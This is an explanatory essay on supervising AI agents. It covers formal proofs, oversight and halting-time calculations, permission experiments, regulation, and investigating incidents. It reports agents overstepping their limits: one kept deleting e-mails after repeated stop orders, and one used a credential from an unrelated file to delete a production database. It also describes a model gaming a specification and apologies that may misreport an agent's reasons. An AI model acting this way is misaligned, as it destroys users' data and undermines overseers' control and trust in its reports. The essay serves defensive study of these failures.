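The proofs described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) began with existing fuzz tests, which feed random data to software to try to make it crash. Software combines a library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It then mechanically generates a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude writes a proof of this statement, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program called Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the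 patched version.

Claude could game this objective by rewriting a program so that it trivially can't crash. The scoring therefore penalises patches, and the project logs and audits all of them. The agent that writes the proofs needs supervision too, even though Rocq checks every step.

No amount of testing could prove that a program never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 of them. A project in which Claude wrote such proofs covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had taken about 20 person-years.

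People no longer need to watch those programs for crashes on those inputs, provided three assumptions hold. Lim and colleagues explain that the statement must express what people want, the formal models of the processor and operating system must match the real ones, and Rocq and the computer it runs on must work correctly.

They invent a library that reads data in pieces to show how the statement can fall short. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this test never crashes would be correct. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is ordinary use, so anyone who trusted the label "verified" would be misled. Lim and colleagues have built broader test programs for 29 libraries, meant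 to cover every permitted order of calls. These programs are harder to prove crash-free, and someone must still decide which orders are permitted.

The model of the machine can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports AI-written proofs about xv6, a small operating system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal processor model that the proofs relied on. The proofs show, for example, that the kernel doesn't crash, but not yet that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't read another's data.

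An AI system that writes the formal statement to be proved can make that statement useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof, so a person has to read the statement, though not the proof.

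Someone also has to keep the proof current. It applies to one compiled program, so a new version of the library needs a new proof. A new proof is also needed if a user starts sending 100-megabyte files. For a language-model agent, a proof works best for firm limits in the harness, such as never running a forbidden command. It can't show that a user would have approved of a particular deletion, because nobody can formally specify everything a user would approve of.

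### When better training justifies fewer checks

A well-trained agent may need less checking, but its owner needs enough evidence to justify the risk. Suppose the owner wants to be 95 per cent confident that the agent does serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. At exactly that rate, the chance of n tasks in a row without serious harm is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 tasks, so the owner needs a harm-free run of that length. If the checks miss a quarter of harmful acts at random, the run must be about 40,000 tasks.

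The tasks used to test an agent should resemble its real work and should not have been part of its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, so its nearly perfect result there was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. After a change of model or harness, the owner may have to start counting test results again.

If an agent's record is good enough, its owner can reduce checks, starting with actions that can be undone. A random sample is still worth checking, because if all checks stop, the record will look clean whatever the agent does.

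In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to generally give human oversight priority for now, even over its other ethical values. Because training is imperfect, models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". People must therefore be able to correct such errors and limit their effects. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction.

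The company supports this by comparing four cases.

| | Model has good values | Model has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts oversight | People lose a little | People can avert disasters |
| Model does not accept oversight | People may avoid catastrophe, by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

The comparison depends on a few quantities. Let q be the chance that the model has bad values, D the damage it would then do, s the chance that oversight prevents that damage, and c the loss when a good model defers to people. Oversight is worth having when

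```
q × s × D  >  (1 − q) × c
```

If q is 1 per cent and s is 50 per cent, the damage must be at least about 200 times the loss from deferring. A catastrophe easily meets that condition, but a misfiled document may not. The case is weaker if the loss from deferring is large or if oversight rarely works.

Anthropic admits that it may be restricting a trustworthy model in ways it would regret if it could verify that the model is trustworthy. It also says that its approach to the issue may be wrong. It expects to give Claude more freedom as research makes trust easier to establish, but does not tie this to a date or a failure rate.

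### Who checks the supervisor?

A supervisor also works by rules, plans or learned habits, so it can fail in the same ways as an agent. Supervision only has to reduce harm, so it doesn't require a perfect supervisor at the top. A second fallible check can reduce harm if it catches errors the first one misses.

Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. The table shows the share of faults that would get past all the available checkers if each missed 25 per cent, first if their errors are independent, and then if a fifth of all faults are invisible to every checker.

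| Checkers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 20.0% |

A hundred checkers with the same blind spot would still miss 20 per cent. Checkers can share a blind spot when they are copies of one model or when they all rely on the same wrong document. The Ombudsman relied on such a document when he checked Robodebt against the department's own rules.

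A checker that uses a different method is more likely to make different mistakes. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, another proof system. Claude attacked the program with fuzz tests, after the author had removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code was sound. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. They also found that a 156-byte file falsely labelled as containing exabytes of data could crash an unproved part of the program.

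Fuzzing covers far fewer inputs than a proof, but it runs the real program, including the parts that the proof assumes are correct. *Keel* (2026) reports fuzzing a proof checker that had itself been formally verified. About 64 million altered inputs caused no crash, which is evidence that the proof's assumptions held, though a proof could still rest on a wrong statement.

The chain of supervisors can end with a check simple enough for a person to inspect fully, such as a spending limit, and with people who can compare the results with what they wanted. The people an agent harms often notice first, but they may have no power to stop it. For Claude, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety. Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against misusing this authority and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust. Until outsiders can examine those safeguards,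 they have to rely on Anthropic to check itself.

### The case against heavy supervision

Supervision takes time. If a person spends 15 seconds approving each of an agent's 200 steps, the approvals take 50 minutes. Extra checkers also block more harmless actions. Two independent checkers that each wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless actions will together stop almost 10 per cent.

Requiring approval for every action can also do harm, because waiting is often unsafe. If an agent finishes a security repair on Friday and nobody approves it until Monday, attackers have the weekend to exploit the flaw.

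The most serious objection to supervision is that false assurance can make a supervised agent more dangerous than an unsupervised one. If a checker stops 75 per cent of harmful actions, but the owner then feels safe enough to give the agent ten times as many risky tasks, the harm rises to 2.5 times its original level. Similarly, a favourable review helped the faulty Robodebt scheme to continue.

These objections are strongest against checks that apply equally to every action, and against checks whose error rate nobody has measured. An owner can measure that rate by planting known faults and counting how many the supervisor catches. If it catches few, the owner should replace it or give the agent less power, since more checks of the same kind would mostly add cost.

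## Choosing the supervision

Every check misses some failures, so an owner should choose checks according to how the agent is likely to fail. A person who approves an agent's refunds one at a time may never notice that the agent has slowly become more generous, because each refund looks reasonable. A monthly audit would probably reveal that trend, but would come far too late to stop a faulty router that sends thousands of orders a second.

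| How the agent chooses | Typical failure | Supervision that fits |
|---|---|---|
| By rules | Repeats a wrong action at full speed | Output limits, automatic stops |
| By a goal | Reaches the goal by harmful means | Narrow permissions, approval before irreversible steps |
| By what it has learned | Changes into something nobody has tested | Release checks, drift alarms, rollback |

Output limits suit reflex agents because their normal output is easy to predict. If a payroll program has never made more than 320 payments in a month, the owner can have separate software stop it at 350. A limit doesn't catch a wrong rule that produces the expected amount of output. It would not have caught Robodebt's averaging, because the department meant to send that many letters.

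A goal-based agent's most harmful plan may need only one ordinary-looking command, which no output limit would catch. The owner should remove every permission the job doesn't require, since a plan fails if the harness blocks one of its steps. Some jobs require dangerous permissions. For example, an agent that maintains a server must sometimes delete files, and a person should approve each irreversible deletion.

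Permissions do little to prevent an agent from learning bad behaviour. For example, a customer-service agent can learn to give too many refunds while staying within its authorisation. Its owner needs release checks, drift alarms and rollback.

A language-model agent that handles complaints combines all three kinds of agent, so it needs all of these checks. Its harness could suspend it after $2,000 of refunds in an hour and refuse to close an account without a person's approval. The owner could also test every change to the agent's model or memory, and set an alarm for a rise in the share of complaints that end in a refund. How strict each check should be depends on how fast losses would build up.

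### The loss before a halt

For harm that builds up action by action, a short calculation gives the size of the problem:

```
expected loss = harmful actions per minute × loss per action × halting time
halting time  = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop
```

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a minute, 2 per cent of them are harmful, and each harmful one costs $50. The average loss is $10 a minute, so if 30 minutes pass between the first harmful action and the halt, the expected loss is $300.

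Breaking the halting time into stages shows where to spend money. If 20 of those 30 minutes go to detecting the problem, 8 to deciding what to do and 2 to stopping the agent, a faster off switch can save at most $20, while an alarm that cuts detection to 2 minutes saves $180.

The loss estimate should use the share of actions that are harmful during a failure, which may be much higher than on an ordinary day. If a bad update makes every action harmful, the same agent loses $500 a minute, or $15,000 in half an hour.

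The owner can also work backwards from a loss they can afford. At $500 a minute, a limit of $1,000 allows two minutes to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, which is too short for someone with other work to do. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so it would have had to stop within six seconds to keep its loss to $1 million. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built.

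A cap of 20 refunds an hour, each of at most $50, limits the loss on refunds to $1,000 an hour, even if nobody detects a problem. The cap will also delay legitimate refunds on a busy day, so the owner should use records of busy days to set it.

Detection is slow when it depends on sampling. Suppose the only check is a person who reviews one action in 20, chosen at random, in real time. On average, the agent will have taken 20 harmful actions and lost $1,000 by the time the reviewer sees one. At 0.2 harmful actions a minute, that takes 100 minutes. Running the agent more slowly would not reduce the average loss, because the reviewer would still see only one harmful action in 20. Reviewing one action in five would reduce it to $250, but would take four times the work.

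Checking for drift in smaller batches makes an alarm faster but causes more false alarms. Suppose an agent normally gives refunds for 20 per cent of complaints, and the alarm sounds when the share in a batch reaches 28 per cent. With batches of 50 complaints, about 11 per cent of batches will set it off by chance, and people will soon ignore it. With batches of 200, only about 0.4 per cent will. But an agent that handles 200 complaints a day needs a whole day to fill a batch of that size. If the share jumps to 35 per cent, the agent will give about 30 needless refunds, worth $1,500, before the alarm can sound.

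### A stop command that did not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had trouble with the last part of the halting time. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and could manage her e-mail. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had gone well in a test inbox, where Goldman (2026) reports she had used it for weeks. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost.

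The agent started deleting e-mails. Yue's screenshot shows she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

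Yue took a minute to go from her first question to ordering the agent to stop, and at least two more minutes to make it stop. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. If that is right, a working stop command existed, but a user in a hurry had to know its exact wording.

Both of Yue's safeguards were messages to the agent. Compaction removed the first from its conversation, and the agent carried on despite the second. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise was also a message, so a later compaction could remove it.

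A dependable stop works from outside the agent, by ending its process or withdrawing its access to the account. The owner should be able to trigger it from wherever they are likely to be, and should practise and time the stop while the agent is busy with a job of realistic size. The trial in a small inbox never triggered compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem with it.

Some agents can also do harm by stopping halfway, for example between cancelling a flight and booking another. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. A travel-booking agent might halt safely by accepting no new tasks and immediately passing any half-finished booking to a person.

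### When the first act does all the damage

Like the formula for spacing inspections, the loss calculation fails for a single irreversible act. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database worth $500,000, a halting time of zero gives a loss of zero, but the database has gone. The calculation for such an act leaves out halting time altogether:

```
expected loss = chance of the act × loss × share of such acts the check misses
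```

If the chance of the deletion is 1 in 1,000 on any day, the expected loss without a check is $500 a day. A reviewer who must approve deletions beforehand and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones lowers the expected loss to $100 a day, so the check is worth up to $400 a day. If the agent never needs to delete databases, withdrawing its permission to delete them costs almost nothing and removes the whole $500.

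A third option is to make the act reversible. The harness could move deleted files to a store that the agent can't empty and keep them there for 30 days. Halting time then matters again, and the owner has that long to notice the mistake. Publishing a secret or paying a thief can't be reversed this way, so those acts still need a check beforehand.

### What approvals cost

Some owners respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve every action. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. The review takes about 2.8 hours a day. If 1 per cent of the actions are harmful and she catches 80 per cent of those, she stops four a day and misses one.

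At $40 an hour, her time costs $111 a day. If each harmful action would have cost $50, the four she stops save $200, so the approvals pay for themselves. They lose money if she catches fewer than 44 per cent of the harmful actions, and she may not notice that her rate has fallen, because she doesn't see the ones she misses.

She also spends 99 per cent of her time on harmless actions. If software could pick out the riskiest 50, she could spend two minutes on each and finish in an hour and 40 minutes. Suppose the extra time lets her catch 95 per cent of the harmful actions she reviews. The result then depends mostly on the software. If it fails to pass on 14 per cent of the harmful actions, 0.7 a day will never reach her, and she will miss another 0.2. The total of 0.9 a day is about the same as before, but she works an hour less.

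The 14 per cent figure comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested a language model that sorts agents' tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete things. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the sorting let through 14 per cent of the tools the ban should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan chose many ambiguous tools for the test, so the results might be better with ordinary ones.

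### What human supervisors miss

It is a lot to expect a reviewer to catch 80 per cent of harmful actions when 99 of every 100 actions are harmless. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A reviewer who spends 2.8 hours a day on approvals would be watching for more than five times that long. Approving requests is more active than watching a dial, so the limit may not apply exactly, but it is a good reason to schedule short sessions.

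Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, and can presumably click "approve" just as inattentively.

Automation also weakens the skills an operator needs in an emergency. People who only monitor a plant get little practice at running it, and they don't know its current state as well as someone who has been controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm at night has no such preparation and so takes longer to decide. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely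 have to step in.

Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system. An owner who plants faults to test reviewers or keep them alert can reduce that risk by telling them in advance that some requests are tests, and by identifying each test as soon as the reviewer has decided.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems' output. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it.

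*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar problems when 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They made generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. So an owner can't judge a reviewer by how confident the reviewer feels.

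Showing people more of what the agent did is not enough. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) could read a list of the agent's steps with summaries, but still missed small errors with large effects. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people who supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with hidden terms. Some kept switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

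In that experiment, supervising the agent still made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. They often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms. A supervisor can do this without fully understanding what the agent is doing, but will also end some tasks that would have gone well.

### Seven actions nobody asked for

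Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, tested how well ordinary people control an agent's permissions. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

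One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, let some run automatically and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

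| | Approved every action | Model referred some | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

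No task that day required private data, so a rule of "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without getting in the way of the participants' work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, which is understandable, since they didn't know what would come up that day. However, when the assistant later asked to take actions that participants had said before the experiment it should never take, they approved 24 of the 56 requests.

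In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions and three necessary ones to the participants, who approved nearly half of the seven. If the system had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all the unrequested actions but also the three necessary ones. That would be worthwhile for actions such as deleting files, but probably not for telling a driver where to wait.

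Even the group that decided everything blocked only about 60 per cent of harmful actions. At that rate, the reviewer in the example of 500 actions a day would let two harmful ones through daily. The participants were also much quicker than that reviewer, taking about eight seconds per decision.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group that decided everything, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many people would welcome such a call. But 35 per cent let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The participants had nothing real to lose, so people may be more careful with their own money and files.

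The experiment can't show why the third group approved more, because the three designs differed in several ways at once and this group saw only the requests that its own "ask" rules produced. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group did significantly worse than the group that approved everything, but not significantly worse than the group with the model.

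Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so surveying them would not have revealed the difference. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule will let through or send back to them. The system could also propose narrower rules based on their past decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient and asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could give users a short countdown in which to cancel.

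### What the law requires

The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires automatic limits for US stockbrokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

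The broker has to review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them. Knight Capital reviewed its controls, but the SEC found that the review mostly listed the existing ones and checked that they worked as intended, so it could not find a missing control. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, according to a footnote in the SEC's order, but not for the router that failed.

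The rule lets brokers choose their own limits, so they can set them too high to be useful. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, found firms with unreasonable limits and poor records of how they had chosen them. FINRA has so far been less specific about AI agents. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises FINRA's view that agents may need new oversight, including tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can reach.

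The European Union's AI Act relies more on people. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

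Article 14 also requires developers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach for concentrating on developers and doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have only eight seconds for each decision. A regulator could instead ask what share of planted faults the reviewers catch.

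The Article requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but sets no maximum halting time. The company therefore has to decide how much oversight is enough and how quickly the system must halt. An assistant that tidies someone's e-mail would probably not count as high-risk, so the law would not have guaranteed Yue a working stop button.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties were postponed partly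 because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

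## Finding the cause after an incident

The quickest ways to get an agent working again after an incident can destroy the evidence. Restarting the agent may erase its conversation, and updating it may overwrite the version that failed. An investigator should therefore stop the agent, copy everything that could have affected its choices, and rebuild the sequence of events before experimenting.

If harm is still going on, stopping it comes first, whatever evidence that costs. Where there is a choice, pausing the process is better than killing it, because a paused program keeps its working memory. The investigator should then save these records before anyone changes them:

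| What to save | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, with every tool call and result | What the agent perceived and did |
| Exact versions of the model, harness and settings | Whether an update came before the failure |
| Memory files and standing instructions | What the agent had learned or been told |
| Permissions and credentials, with what each allowed | What the agent was able to do |
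| Logs of the systems the agent acted on | Whether the agent's own record is right |

The investigator should save both the full conversation and the text the model was working from, because the two may differ. They did when compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait from the model's working text.

The next step is to put all these records on one timeline. It should start well before the run, because a permission granted months earlier may have made the harm possible.

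### Tests that tell the causes apart

The investigator needs to run the tests on an isolated copy of the system with fake credentials, since a faithful replay may repeat the harm. They should change one thing at a time.

| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same input on the same version | Harm every time | A fixed rule or a strong tendency |
| | Harm sometimes | A choice that varies by chance |
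| | Harm never | Too few replays, or something missing from the copy |
| Change the goal, keep the situation | Harm stops | A means to the original goal |
| | Harm continues | A rule or habit that the situation triggers |
| Restore an earlier version or clear the memory | Harm stops | Something learned or changed since then |
| | Harm continues | A cause outside what was restored or cleared |

An example from *TRACE* (2026) shows how the tests work together. Researchers planted an out-of-date instruction file in an agent that processes invoices. The file set the limit for routine payment at $50,000, while the company's policy set it at $25,000, so the agent misrouted a $45,000 invoice. Replaying such a case should reproduce the mistake almost every time. The agent should also make the mistake when asked only to name the right department for the invoice, and after its memory of past sessions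 is cleared. Correcting the file should end the mistake. Although a language model applies the rule, the fault is in the rule itself, and retraining the model would not correct the file.

Investigators have to replay an incident several times because a language model's output is usually partly random. If an agent deletes files in 20 per cent of runs, a single replay has an 80 per cent chance of not reproducing the deletion, and ten replays will all fail to reproduce it about 11 per cent of the time.

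Comparing two versions takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose the agent deletes files in 6 of 20 replays, and in 2 of 20 after someone clears its memory. This is only weak evidence that the memory is the cause, because even if clearing it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time. With 30 of 100 against 10 of 100, that probability falls below one in 1,000.

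An investigator can also cut the saved conversation partway through and let the agent continue from there. Suppose 50 replays from the beginning lead to 3 deletions, 50 from just after an error message lead to 4, and 50 from just after the agent finds a password lead to 40. Finding the password made the deletion likely, and the error message had little effect. Starting late also saves work when the harm is rare, because few replays from the beginning would reach it.

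### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest description is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

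To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

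Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms the command and the token but differs from Crane's account on other points.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Every token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
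| Recovery | Still no answer after 30 hours, so he restored a three-month-old copy | Railway later recovered all the data |

The two accounts of the recovery can both be true, since Crane wrote first. Railway also said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it had restored the data. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published the agent's full log, so the exact wording of the task and the agent's reason for the deletion remain unconfirmed.

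Other reports conflict with these accounts on some details. TechSpot reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane describes a staging task. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, mentions an AWS key instead of a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic only supplied the model. An investigator who started from the wrong key or company would look for the fault in the wrong place.

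The token should not have had permission to delete volumes. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could do more. Abdelwahab agrees that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the command, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. Preventing a repeat requires changing the token's permissions, so this was a fault in the rules.

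A narrower token would not have changed how the agent approached its task. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a credential from an unrelated file to get past an error. It may have wrongly believed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may have given too little weight to losing data. The investigator could test these explanations in replays by adding a line to the tool's output stating that the volume held live customer data. If the agent's only problem was a mistaken belief, it should then leave the volume alone. If it still deleted the volume, the fault would lie in its objective.

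Nothing in either account suggests that the agent had learned this behaviour in use. Neither mentions lessons saved from earlier sessions, a recent update or a gradual change in behaviour, but this is weak evidence because neither author seems to have looked for them. Repeating the replays with any saved memory cleared would be a better test, and running an older model would show whether newer training had made a difference.

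### Why the apology is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Futurism points out that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

When the model answered Crane, it had the text of the conversation, which would normally include its own commands, so it could report those accurately. But it may have had no record of why it chose them. If so, it could only write an explanation that fitted the text. An investigator can test this by giving the same log to a different model and asking it to answer as the agent. If the second model writes much the same apology, the original probably drew on nothing beyond the log.

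Agents also apologise after quite different accidents. In 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database, and Fortune (2025) reported that it admitted to panicking when it saw empty query results. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blames "my own carelessness". Suppose an agent blames a guess for 90 per cent of the accidents that guessing caused, and for 80 per cent of the accidents with another cause. An investigator who thought a guess was 50 per cent likely should then raise that to only 53 per cent when the agent blames one.

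The PocketOS apology also doesn't mention that the token for managing domains could delete a database. It lists only what the agent did wrong, so anyone who relied on it would miss the fault that was easiest to repair. The apology is more useful as a list of claims to check. For example, the agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and the log would show whether it had run any command to find out.

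### How a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair

The apology quotes a rule from the agent's instructions against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't cover it. If the agent's objective gives too little weight to lost data, adding the rule "never delete a volume" may not be enough. The agent may still overwrite the volume, or reset the database inside it, the next time that looks like the quickest way past an error.

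| Real cause | Wrong diagnosis | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ignores lost data | Missing prohibition | Ban one command | Every other way to lose the data |
| Token allows too much | Badly trained model | Retrain or replace the model | The token, for the next agent or a thief |
| Bad lesson in memory | Unclear request | Reword the request | The lesson |
| Harm in one run out of five | Passing glitch | None, after one clean replay | The same risk |

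A wrong repair can also spread the damage, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

When the cause is still uncertain, the safest repairs work for several possible causes. Railway now delays deletions sent through its programming interface for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. An owner can undo a deletion whether it came from a wrong belief, a poor objective or a person's typing mistake. The delay doesn't help if an agent copies data to the wrong place. Crane's list of needed changes includes confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself and tokens limited to particular operations. These would limit what the agent could do, but its tendency to borrow credentials would need a separate repair.

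### What usually breaks in agent software

The cause of an incident may be an ordinary software bug. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and examined a sample of 385 faults by hand. They sorted these into 34 types in four groups. (The published counts for the groups add up to 370.)

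| Where the fault was | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A library update breaks the agent |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The agent doesn't stop when it should |
| Context and memory | 67 | The program misreads a file or the model's output |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent sends a tool the wrong arguments |

The most common root cause, at 28 per cent, was one part supplying data in a different form from the one another part expected. Changes in outside software that the agent depended on came second, at 22 per cent. Retraining a model would be a poor way to fix either problem.

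Some symptoms indicate the cause of a failure better than others. Of 28 failures to install required software, 26 came from changes in outside software. Strange behaviour by the agent was less informative, because its most common cause, faulty handling of the agent's stored state, accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to trace the agent's steps, state and tool calls instead of diagnosing from the symptom alone.

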